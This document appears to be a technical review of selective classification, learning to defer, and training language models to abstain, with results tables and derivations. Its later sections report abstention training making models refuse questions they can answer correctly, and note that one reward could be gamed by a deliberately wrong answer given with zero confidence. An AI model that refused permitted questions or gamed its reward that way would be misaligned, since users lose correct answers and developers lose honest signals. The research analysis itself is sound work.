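Both papers used the datasets and the VGG-16 network from the original SelectiveNet experiments. The table gives selective error in percent for Deep Gamblers (DG), self-adaptive training (SAT) and SelectiveNet (SN). The DG results come from one network per dataset, evaluated at different thresholds, whereas the SN results come from a separate network for each coverage. The SN entries at full coverage are the errors of an ordinary network.

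| Coverage | CIFAR-10, DG | CIFAR-10, SAT | CIFAR-10, SN | Cats vs. Dogs, DG | Cats vs. Dogs, SAT | Cats vs. Dogs, SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.12 | 6.05 | 6.79 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| 0.95 | 3.49 | 3.37 | 4.16 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.90 | 2.19 | 1.93 | 2.43 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 0.85 | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.43 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
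| 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.32 | – | – | – |

In 2019, Deep Gamblers beat SelectiveNet at high coverage on both datasets but had higher error at the lowest coverages. In 2020, self-adaptive training matched or beat SelectiveNet in nearly every comparison. On SVHN at 0.90 coverage, the error was 0.60% for self-adaptive training, 0.76% for Deep Gamblers and 0.82% for SelectiveNet.

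Both papers copied SelectiveNet's figures from the original publication instead of training it again. The new networks were also more accurate before they abstained on anything. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers made about 10% fewer errors than the ordinary network at full coverage, so some of its lead over SelectiveNet may not come from abstention. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They tried 40 payoffs on CIFAR-10 and picked one using 2,000 validation images.

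Even so, these results weaken the case for putting the coverage target into the loss. A single network with an adjustable threshold matched or beat networks trained for each coverage at most of the coverages tested. Choosing a different payoff for each coverage didn't reliably help either. At 0.95 coverage on CIFAR-10, the network picked for that coverage had an error of 3.76%, compared with 3.49% for the one picked overall. On Cats vs. Dogs, the network picked for that coverage did better, with an error of 0.88% compared with 1.23%.

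### Training with a real price

The payoff in Deep Gamblers is a training setting that developers tune for the best results. Research on learning with rejection starts instead from the abstention loss behind Chow's rule. This loss is 1 for a mistake and $d$ for an abstention, where $d$ reflects how much an abstention actually harms the user.

A network can't learn from this loss directly because the loss depends on yes-or-no decisions. SelectiveNet avoids this problem by using smooth scores. Finding the best decisions by other means is computationally infeasible for most kinds of model. Researchers therefore train with a surrogate loss, a function that is easier to minimize and favors the same decisions. Cross-entropy is the usual surrogate for the error rate.

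One way to build a surrogate is to smooth the steps. Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021), in *RISAN*, trained two-class networks with labels $y = \pm 1$. The network outputs a prediction $f$ and a band width $\rho$, and abstains when $f$ lies between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. Their loss is

$$2d\,\sigma(yf - \rho) + 2(1-d)\,\sigma(yf + \rho),$$

where $\sigma$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as its argument rises. Well away from the edges of the band, the loss is close to 0 for a correct answer, $2d$ for abstaining and 2 for a mistake, which is twice the true loss in each case.

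### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate is useful only if making it small also makes the true loss small. Consistency is the formal version of this requirement, and a surrogate proposed by Cortes and colleagues in 2016 shows how it works. They trained a predictor $h$, whose sign is the answer, and a separate function $r$, called a rejector, which allows the answer when it is positive. For two classes, their surrogate is

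$$\max\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - yh),\ \ d\Big(1 - \frac{r}{1-2d}\Big),\ \ 0\right).$$

When $d = 0.2$, the best outputs for an input whose best answer is "+1" are $h = 2.6$ and $r = 0.6$, which give a surrogate loss of 0 if the answer is right and 2.6 if it is wrong. The best outputs for abstaining are $h = 0$ and $r = -0.96$, which give a surrogate loss of 0.52 whatever the label. These three surrogate losses are 2.6 times the true losses of 0, 1 and 0.2. A learner that minimizes the expected surrogate loss on every input therefore abstains on exactly the same inputs as Chow's rule.

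This property, called Bayes-consistency, means that as the surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the abstention loss approaches its own. Cortes and colleagues also showed that the excess abstention loss is at most the excess surrogate loss divided by $(1-d)(1-2d)$. This bound is about 2 times the excess surrogate loss when $d = 0.2$ and about 18 times when $d = 0.45$, so the guarantee is much weaker when the penalty for abstaining is close to the expected penalty for guessing.

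Bayes-consistency assumes that the learner can choose any function. In *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) point out that it gives no guarantee for a restricted family of functions, or for a learner that only gets near the minimum. They proved bounds that apply to a specific family, such as the functions a certain kind of network can compute. If a function's surrogate loss is within a known distance of the best in the family, the bounds also limit how far its abstention loss is from the best. They contain an extra term that is usually above zero for restricted families, so they don't guarantee that a real network will find its best decisions.

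All these guarantees concern decisions at one price. A user with a coverage target will move the threshold, so the rejector must also rank inputs well. In the example above, the ideal rejector outputs only 0.6 or −0.96. This shows which inputs to answer at a price of 0.2, but not which of them to drop next. A real rejector gives a wider range of values, but consistency alone doesn't guarantee that their order is reliable.

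### A separate rejector or an abstention score

Instead of training a separate rejector, a developer can add an abstention class and abstain when its score is the highest. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the first consistent surrogate of this kind for more than two classes. Mao and colleagues derived it in a few lines. Treat "abstain" as one more possible output. The abstention loss then equals

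$$\mathbb{1}[\text{output} \ne y] + (1-d)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{output} \ne \text{abstain}] - (1-d),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A correct answer gives 0, a wrong one gives 1, and abstaining gives $d$. The last term is constant. Replacing each of the other two with a cross-entropy gives

$$-\log p_y - (1-d)\log p_{\text{abs}}.$$

For an ideal learner, this loss is lowest when $p_k = \eta_k/(2-d)$ and $p_{\text{abs}} = (1-d)/(2-d)$. With $d = 0.2$, the abstention class always gets 0.44. If the top class has a true probability of 0.85, it gets 0.47 and the network answers. If its true probability is 0.75, it gets 0.42 and the network abstains.

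This matters when the user wants a different coverage. In Deep Gamblers, the abstention probability varies between inputs and can serve as the score. Here the ideal abstention probability is the same for every input, so a threshold on it would be useless. The user can instead threshold the largest class probability, or its margin over the abstention class. Either one gives the same ranking as softmax response.

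Extending the separate rejector to more than two classes took longer. Ni and colleagues left the problem open in 2019, and Mao and colleagues solved it in 2023. They showed that a broad group of candidate losses cannot work, then constructed losses that do. A separate rejector can also express some solutions with simpler functions, as in the example of inputs on a disc.

A second open problem concerned tasks that a model can solve perfectly. Mozannar and colleagues found in 2023 that training with the cross-entropy losses for abstention scores can fail to find the perfect solution even when the network can represent it. They proposed a loss that does find it but could not establish whether that loss is Bayes-consistent. Mao and colleagues obtained both properties, for abstention scores and for separate rejectors, by first training an ordinary classifier and then keeping it fixed while learning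 only when to abstain.

The two-stage version for abstention scores consistently beat the earlier one-stage losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, as the version with a separate rejector had. This is some evidence against the idea that the classifier and the selection function must learn together, because the better method trains the classifier in the ordinary way and then leaves it unchanged.

Recent work has moved from abstention to deferral, which means choosing who answers instead of the model. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers both. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) cites deferral losses that are Bayes-consistent and can also find a perfect solution when one exists. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also studies deferral.

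### When the price is someone else's mistake

A constant price treats all abstentions alike. But if a doctor or loan officer takes over, the cost of abstaining depends on whether that person gets the case right. Learning to defer accounts for this by including the expert's decision in the cost. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) credit Madras and colleagues with doing this first, in 2018.

The loss on an example is 1 if the model or expert that answers it is wrong. Many versions add a penalty for consulting the expert, so the expected loss from deferring an input is that penalty plus the expert's chance of error on that input. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), for instance, the penalty is 0.1, and the total is divided by 1.1 to keep it at or below 1.

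The surrogate for the abstention class needs only one change. With no fee, the price $d$ is 0 on training examples that the expert got right and 1 on the others, so the loss becomes

$$-\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

Mozannar and Sontag derived a loss that trains the network to defer to an expert when the expert is more likely to be right than the network's own best answer. They proved that this loss is consistent.

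The expert's accuracy also affects which inputs to hand over at a fixed coverage. Suppose a bank can review one of two applications. The classifier has a 30% chance of error on the first and the reviewer has 25%. On the second, the classifier has 20% and the reviewer 2%. A threshold on the classifier's confidence would refer the first application, leaving an average error of 22.5%. Referring the second instead lowers the average to 16%, even though it raises the selective error from 20% to 30%. To minimize total error, the bank should rank inputs by how much the classifier's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's.

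Learning that difference takes more data. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) lists the usual requirements, including recorded expert predictions for the training data and experts whose behavior stays the same between training and use. A bank that replaces its reviewers may have to collect decisions from the new ones.

### Workload limits bring the coverage target back

If the expert is better than the classifier on most inputs and the fee is low, the best policy is to defer most of them. Experts have limited time, so researchers have capped the number of cases each one receives. Alves and colleagues, in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), estimate each expert's errors from past data and then assign cases within each expert's cap. With a single expert, capping the share of cases deferred is the same as setting a minimum coverage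 for the classifier.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) considers deferral to an expert who gets tired. In its CIFAR-100 simulations, the expert's accuracy peaks at between 80% and 100% early in a run of 200 cases, then declines towards 40% to 50% as work accumulates. The classifier's accuracy is 65%, so deferring improves accuracy while the expert is fresh but reduces it once the expert is exhausted. The expected loss from deferring a case therefore depends on how many cases the expert has already seen.

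Their system sets both a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases deferred. During training, one penalty grows when the share is too high and another grows when it is too low, much like the self-adjusting penalties in controlled abstention networks. Limits of 55% and 65% give a coverage of about 40%. The system was more accurate than four earlier deferral methods at every coverage on four image datasets. But the experts were simulations that followed the same type of fatigue curve in training and testing, so the results don't show how well the system would predict when a real radiologist gets tired.

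Queues have a similar effect on the price. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes a penalty for keeping cases waiting, so the penalty for deferring is higher when the expert already has a backlog. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each person or model its own long-run capacity limit and learns what each is good at as they work.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) controls workload without any training for deferral. It uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Requiring a higher probability makes the sets larger and sends more cases to experts. With one of the three ways of building the sets, a very low probability also increases the workload, because it produces many empty sets, which go to an expert too. A user with a workload target would have to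 plot workload over the full range of probabilities before choosing a setting.

### What the user has to know

Suppose a wrong loan decision costs the bank $200 on average, a review costs $20, and reviewers err on 4% of applications. Dividing the review cost by the cost of a mistake gives 0.1, and adding the reviewers' error rate gives a price of 0.14. The bank should refer any application on which the classifier has more than a 14% chance of error. This requires all three figures and a classifier whose probabilities are accurate around 14%.

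To set a coverage, an organization needs only its numbers of applications and reviews, and a classifier that ranks applications well. For a user who can state a tolerable error rate but not a price, Franc and Prusa's *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* derives an explicit relation between the abstention price and the target risk.

If a recession brings in more borderline applications, a bank with a fixed price on abstention refers more of them to its reviewers, who may fall behind. A bank that resets its threshold to keep coverage at 0.7 keeps its reviewers on schedule but makes more mistakes.

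Kalra and colleagues object that under a coverage target, the abstention rate doesn't depend on the data. They argue that SelectiveNet abstains on inputs it could have answered even when the classes are easy to separate. This is partly right. SelectiveNet can exceed its target, but its training loss still falls when it gives less weight to examples with above-average losses, however small those losses are. The unnecessary reviews cost a bank little if its reviewers are already on salary, but they waste money if it pays by the case.

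A bank that sets its coverage from its review capacity can still check whether that capacity makes sense. Suppose that at a coverage of 0.7, applications at the threshold have a 25% chance of error. Reviewing one more of these would cut the chance of a mistake by 21 percentage points, which is worth $42, and the review costs $20. The bank should hire another reviewer if the 25% estimate is accurate.

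## How are language models trained to abstain, and is their coverage ever fixed?

A language model generates text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so it usually abstains by writing a phrase such as "I don't know". Most recent training methods encourage this by penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions, so coverage depends on the penalty and isn't set directly. No published method appears to train a language model to answer a chosen fraction of questions. Users who need a particular coverage instead set a threshold on a trained model's confidence.

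### Fine-tuning on admissions of uncertainty

R-Tuning, a 2024 method, trains a model to abstain using examples. The developer first asks the model the training questions and checks its answers. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) then wrote a training text for each question, giving the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. After fine-tuning on these texts, an "unsure" answer counts as an abstention. The labels record which questions one version of one model answered correctly, so a new model needs new labels.

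Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning with a threshold on the original model's confidence. They scored confidence with semantic entropy, sampling ten more answers and measuring how much their meanings disagreed. On average across three models and three sets of factual questions, R-Tuning got 29.0% of its answers wrong, while thresholding at the same coverage got 23.6% wrong. R-Tuning's coverage ranged from 15% to 74%, depending on the model and the questions.

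*Refusal Tokens* (2024) instead puts one special token before refusals in the training data and another before ordinary responses. The trained model's probability for the refusal token works much like the probability of an abstention class, and the user can change coverage by moving a threshold on it.

### Rewards that make guessing costly

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point while a mistake and "I don't know" both earn 0, even a small chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

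They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

Answering therefore raises the expected score only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a mistake is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

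This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of $d = 1 - t$. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a mistake loses $1/(1-t)$, so at $t = 0.75$ an abstention loses a quarter as much as a mistake. The scheme sets how sure the model should be before it answers, so the model's coverage depends on how many questions it is that sure about.

Kalai and colleagues proposed this for evaluations, but other researchers use similar scores as rewards in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) subtracts $\lambda$ for a mistake, so the threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 1 gives 50%, and a penalty of 100, its example for medical diagnosis, gives 99%. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake, so its threshold is 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty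 at 1 and makes the abstention reward $r$ adjustable. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p$ exceeds $(1+r)/2$. *TIAR* (2026) varies the abstention reward between questions, based on how often the model's attempts at each one are correct.

Reinforcement learning uses such rewards to compare several responses to the same question. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under TruthRL's rewards, the average is −0.75. The abstention earns 0, which is above average, so training makes it more likely. If mistakes also earned 0, all four responses would have the same reward and comparing them would not change the model.

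### How well models abstain with and without training

Large commercial models have tended to answer too often. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from November 2025, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models that took the test scored below zero, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones. Those results are a year old, and newer models may do better.

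Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested whether training helps a smaller open model, Qwen3-14B, learn when to abstain. They trained it with four variants of reinforcement learning, using three random seeds for each, on 504 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The training prompts stated a confidence threshold of 60%, 75% or 90%, and the tests used 65% and 85%.

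They also trained a separate selector without changing the answering model. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's answers to predict whether an answer was correct. After calibration on 500 other questions, the system gave an answer only if the predicted chance that it was correct exceeded the threshold. The table shows coverage averaged over the two test thresholds. NQ-Open consists of questions that people typed into Google.

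| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA error | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, best variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Original model's calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Stating the threshold was clearly not enough, because the model was still wrong more than 35% of the time, the most that following the threshold would have allowed. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the errors, but the differences between its four variants were inconclusive. The selector did better on TriviaQA and needed less computing. Its three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than abstaining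 on every question would have.

The error rates are somewhat too high because the grading required an exact match with a listed answer. Of 150 responses reviewed, 40 were correct but had been marked wrong. Correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the selector's coverage on TriviaQA from about 41% to 21%, while the best reinforcement learning variant's coverage fell by only 2 percentage points.

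### Why a new price barely changes coverage

Zhang and colleagues retrained models with different rewards for abstaining, keeping the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a mistake. The table gives the resulting coverage for Qwen2.5-7B. PopQA contains many questions about obscure people and things.

| Abstention reward | Ideal threshold | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
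| 0.5 | 75% | 47% | 23% | 73% |
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 52% | 19% | 74% |

The rewards for abstaining imply very different thresholds, but coverage hardly changed. Across three models, it varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, coverage fell when it should have risen. Llama-3.1-8B answered 46% of PopQA questions when the reward for abstaining was 0.5, and 38% when it was −0.5.

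Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a mistake. Raising the abstention reward to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, although an ideal model would then abstain only when its chance of being right was below 5%.

A likely explanation is how the training algorithm, GRPO, scales rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, each earning −1, and one abstention. If abstaining earns −0.9, the abstention is 0.08 above average and the standard deviation is 0.04. If it earns 0, the figures are 0.8 and 0.4. Both give a scaled value of 2, so training reinforces abstention equally in both cases. The size of the abstention reward matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

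Che and colleagues derived a related result for models that rarely answer. When all but one of the $G$ responses in a group are abstentions, scaling gives the one answer a value of $\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong. The developer's chosen penalty for a wrong answer cancels out, so training moves the threshold towards 50%.

Terven and colleagues switched off the division by the standard deviation, but subtracting the average reward could still cancel the threshold's effect. If every response in a group is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, so their differences from the average don't change. Their model could learn from the threshold only when some responses in a group were abstentions.

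### Refusing questions the model can answer

Abstention training can also make a model withhold correct answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with TruthRL's standard rewards, the original models had correctly answered about 16% of the questions that the trained models abstained on.

Che and colleagues produced a much more extreme case by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model's first token could only be a choice to answer or to refuse. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

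The hard questions caused this. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from those questions and left the rest of the training unchanged, the median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000. The same weights control whether the model answers easy and hard questions, so penalties on the hard ones made it less likely to answer any question.

The model then had trouble recovering. Let $a$ be its probability of answering a question, $q$ its chance of being right and $\lambda$ the penalty for a mistake. The expected reward is $a\,[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda]$. A network computes $a$ by applying a sigmoid function to a raw output $v$, and the slope of the reward with respect to $v$ is

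$$a(1-a)\,[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda].$$

For an easy question with $q = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 3$, the slope is 0.2 when $a = 0.5$ but only 0.006 when $a = 0.008$. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the penalty's upward pull on $a$ also weakens as $a$ approaches 0, because its slope contains the same factor $a(1-a)$.

Average reward can hide the problem, because it rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering. Developers therefore also need to track coverage and check whether the model can still answer the questions it refuses.

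A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed within ten steps and stayed that way for about 6,000 more. It eventually recovered on most of the easy questions, but its average probability of answering them was only 0.65. This was a single run, and both experiments used training mixtures designed to create the conditions for collapse. TruthRL and *TIAR* reduced false answers without this collapse into refusal, possibly because their training questions were easier for the model.

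### Setting coverage after training

Che and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and to apply a threshold only in use. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the reported confidence, their reward is

$$2Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2.$$

The squared term rewards accurate confidence. Without the $2Y$ term, a model with a 30% chance of being right could raise its expected reward from 0.79 to 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. With the $2Y$ term, the expected reward is 1.39 for an honest attempt and still 1 for the deliberate mistake. In the 7B experiment, the model trained this way ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

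*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* comes closer to training for coverage. It weights the reward for each answer by the answer's confidence rank within a batch. With four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. The weight is added for a correct answer and subtracted for a wrong one, so confident mistakes are penalized most. The weights are derived from the area under the risk-coverage curve, so the reward takes all coverage levels into account at once.

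On multi-step factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way was right 57% of the time at 50% coverage, compared with 42% after training that rewarded only correct answers. At 10% coverage, the figures were 66% and 46%. Strict error limits still resulted in few answers, with only 3% coverage on medical exam questions when the threshold was chosen for 75% accuracy.

A threshold can also use the confidence of a model that wasn't trained to abstain. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) has a model check its own answers. At a coverage of 0.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen-7B's error was 27.1% with self-checking and 36.9% with the average probability of the answer's tokens. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking did worse, with an error of 39.5% compared with 37.5% for the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

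Zhang and colleagues point out that once a model has learned to abstain by itself, a threshold can only lower coverage further, because the model has already abstained on some questions.

### Stopping part-way through reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so abstaining only at the end can waste a lot of computation. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model abstain at any token. A small network uses the model's internal activations to estimate the chance that the finished response will be correct. If this estimate falls below the reward for abstaining, the model stops and abstains.

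They tested this on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 solved 43% of the problems when it answered them all. At a coverage of 0.1, its accuracy was 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. For Phi-3, accuracy rose from 16% at full coverage to 64%, compared with 34% for the alternatives. Stopping part-way saves less computing than deciding from the question alone, but at a coverage of 0.9 it kept 63% to 86% of those savings.

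Davidov and colleagues explain that a coverage target is hard to include in this kind of training because it limits abstentions across all questions and tokens, while the model has to decide at each token whether to stop. They therefore replace the limit with a reward for abstaining.

A developer can still reach a chosen coverage afterwards. The model finishes a response only if the estimate never falls below the threshold. To have the model answer 70% of questions, the developer can let it complete its responses to a sample of questions, record the lowest estimate during each response, and set the threshold at the 30th percentile of those values.

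### Does the mix of questions rule out a target?

Coverage depends on which questions users ask, which might explain why nobody seems to train language models to a coverage target. Using the same selector and thresholds, Terven and colleagues got coverage of 30.9% on TriviaQA and 9.5% on NQ-Open. At those rates, a service that received equal numbers of questions from each dataset would answer about 20% of them, and one that received nine in ten from TriviaQA would answer about 29%.

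A general chatbot therefore has no single coverage to aim for, and its users may care more about how often its answers are wrong. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a method that controls this error rate, called selective risk, as new questions arrive, even if an adversary chooses them.

But the mix of questions doesn't explain why narrower uses lack coverage targets. An image classifier's coverage also depends on its inputs, and SelectiveNet defines its target on the training data. A company that answers one kind of customer question could likewise define a target on a representative sample of those questions. The batch ranking in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* could also be adapted to train for a target, for example by counting only the most confident 70% of answers in the reward. The paper proposes a similar goal for future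 work, maximizing coverage at a known target risk.

A more likely reason is that a threshold already provides the required coverage with little effort. Zhang and colleagues could match the coverage of every abstention-trained model by moving a threshold, whereas changing the training reward barely affected coverage.

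## Do the gains come from learning when to abstain, or from a better classifier?

The gain is usually small, and most of it comes from a better classifier. A network trained to abstain can beat a threshold on an ordinary network by getting more answers right or by ranking its answers more accurately from most to least reliable. To tell these apart, researchers keep the trained network and replace only its selection score.

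### Discarding the learned selection score

Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, trained networks with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training, then ignored the selection scores that the networks had learned. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Train a network with one of the three methods.
2. Discard its selection mechanism. In SelectiveNet this is the selection head. In Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training it is the abstention class, and a new softmax over the real classes replaces the old probabilities.
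3. Rank inputs by softmax response.
4. Use validation data to set the threshold for the target coverage.

The abstention probability and softmax response can rank photographs differently. Suppose a network gives one photograph probabilities of .48 for "cat", .12 for "dog" and .40 for abstaining, and gives another .55, .40 and .05. The second photograph ranks higher for answering by abstention probability, because its abstention probability is lower. If we remove the abstention class and rescale the other probabilities to sum to 1, "cat" gets .80 for the first photograph and .58 for the second, so the first ranks higher by softmax response.

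The table gives selective error in percent on ImageNet-100, averaged over three runs. "Own" is the learned score, and SR is softmax response on the same network.

| Coverage | Ordinary network, SR | SelectiveNet, own | SelectiveNet, SR | Deep Gamblers, own | Deep Gamblers, SR | Self-adaptive, own | Self-adaptive, SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 14.32 | 13.77 | 13.77 | 13.49 | 13.49 | 13.58 | 13.58 |
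| 0.9 | 8.96 | 9.44 | 7.89 | 8.42 | 8.11 | 8.80 | 8.04 |
| 0.8 | 4.99 | 6.00 | 4.47 | 5.21 | 4.52 | 5.20 | 4.46 |
| 0.7 | 2.83 | 3.38 | 2.21 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.71 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Softmax response beats the learned score for all three methods at every coverage below 1.0 in the table. The ordinary network makes the most mistakes at full coverage, but at a coverage of 0.8 it does better than any of the three methods does with its learned score.

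The test set has 5,000 images, so a coverage of 0.8 means 4,000 answers. The ordinary network gets about 200 of them wrong. Self-adaptive training with softmax response gets about 178 wrong, so the training removed roughly 21 mistakes. When the self-adaptively trained network uses its learned score instead, it gets 208 wrong, more than the ordinary network.

Feng and colleagues explain that a selection head or abstention class has its own weights, which can fail on new inputs even when the classifier does well. They found images on which SelectiveNet made a prediction despite low class probabilities, and others on which it abstained even though its prediction was confident and correct.

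They overstate the advantage of softmax response when they describe it as consistent across all datasets and coverages. On CIFAR-10 at a coverage of 0.7, Deep Gamblers had an error of 0.30% with its own score and 0.43% with softmax response. The difference is only nine images in 7,000, but a later study found a clearer exception.

Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*, repeated the comparison for Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training. On CIFAR-100, softmax response again did better at nearly every coverage. On CelebA, the networks predicted whether a celebrity photograph was labelled "attractive". At a coverage of 0.8, Deep Gamblers had an error of 14.4% with its own score and 13.4% with softmax response. At a coverage of 0.2, its own score did better, with an error of 1.10% compared with 1.65% for softmax response. An ordinary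 network with softmax response had an error of 1.45% at that coverage.

Two features of CelebA's task could each explain why the learned score helps on it. The task has only two classes, and Wu and colleagues suggest that an abstention output is harder to learn with more classes. The label is also subjective, so many examples have no reliably correct answer.

### What the training does to the classifier

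Feng and colleagues attribute the success of the three methods to classifiers that generalize better. At full coverage on ImageNet-100, the ordinary network was 85.68% accurate, SelectiveNet 86.23%, self-adaptive training 86.40% and Deep Gamblers 86.51%. The differences were less than one percentage point, and Deep Gamblers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52 points across runs.

Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training each used the same network at every coverage. These networks were more accurate than the ordinary one at full coverage and at 0.8. They are therefore more like classifier C in the earlier example than classifier B. Classifier C was at least as good as the alternatives on every kind of input, while B gave up accuracy on hard inputs to do better on easy ones.

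SelectiveNet's accuracy of 86.23% is weaker evidence. Feng and colleagues trained a separate SelectiveNet for each coverage and tested it at that coverage, so this network had a target of 100%. With that target, the loss largely prevents the network from ignoring hard examples, so its higher accuracy may come from the additional head or from other details of training.

SelectiveNet failed at very low coverage targets. On ImageNet-100, its selective error was 49% with a target of 0.2 and 99% with a target of 0.1, the latter no better than guessing among 100 classes. Selecting by softmax response instead gave almost the same errors, so the classifier itself had failed. Feng and colleagues suspect that a low target lets the network assign almost no weight to most of the training set. Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training, which have no coverage target, had errors below 1% at a coverage of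 0.1.

### Adding an entropy term

Feng and colleagues noticed that examples with a low selection weight resemble unlabeled examples, because their labels barely affect training. A common way to learn from unlabeled data is to reward confident predictions, so they added the entropy of the class probabilities to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L} + \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

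Entropy is high when the probability is spread across classes and zero when one class has all of it. They set $\beta$ to 0.01 on most datasets and 0.001 on CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet. These weights are small. With $\beta = 0.01$, moving from probabilities of .6 and .4 to .9 and .1 lowers the entropy term by 0.0035. If the favored class is wrong, the same move raises the cross-entropy by 1.39.

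The table shows how the term changed self-adaptive training, with errors in percent. Food101 is a set of food photographs in 101 classes.

| Dataset | Full coverage | Full coverage, with entropy | 0.7, own score | 0.7, SR | 0.7, SR with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StanfordCars | 37.68 | 32.49 | 21.34 | 20.70 | 15.84 |
| Food101 | 16.41 | 16.32 | 4.89 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| ImageNet-100 | 13.58 | 13.18 | 2.71 | 2.33 | 1.81 |

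The source of the improvement differs between datasets. On StanfordCars, the entropy term lowered the error by about five points at both full coverage and 0.7 coverage, so most of the gain came from a better classifier. On Food101, the term made no difference at 0.7 coverage, and the whole gain came from switching to softmax response.

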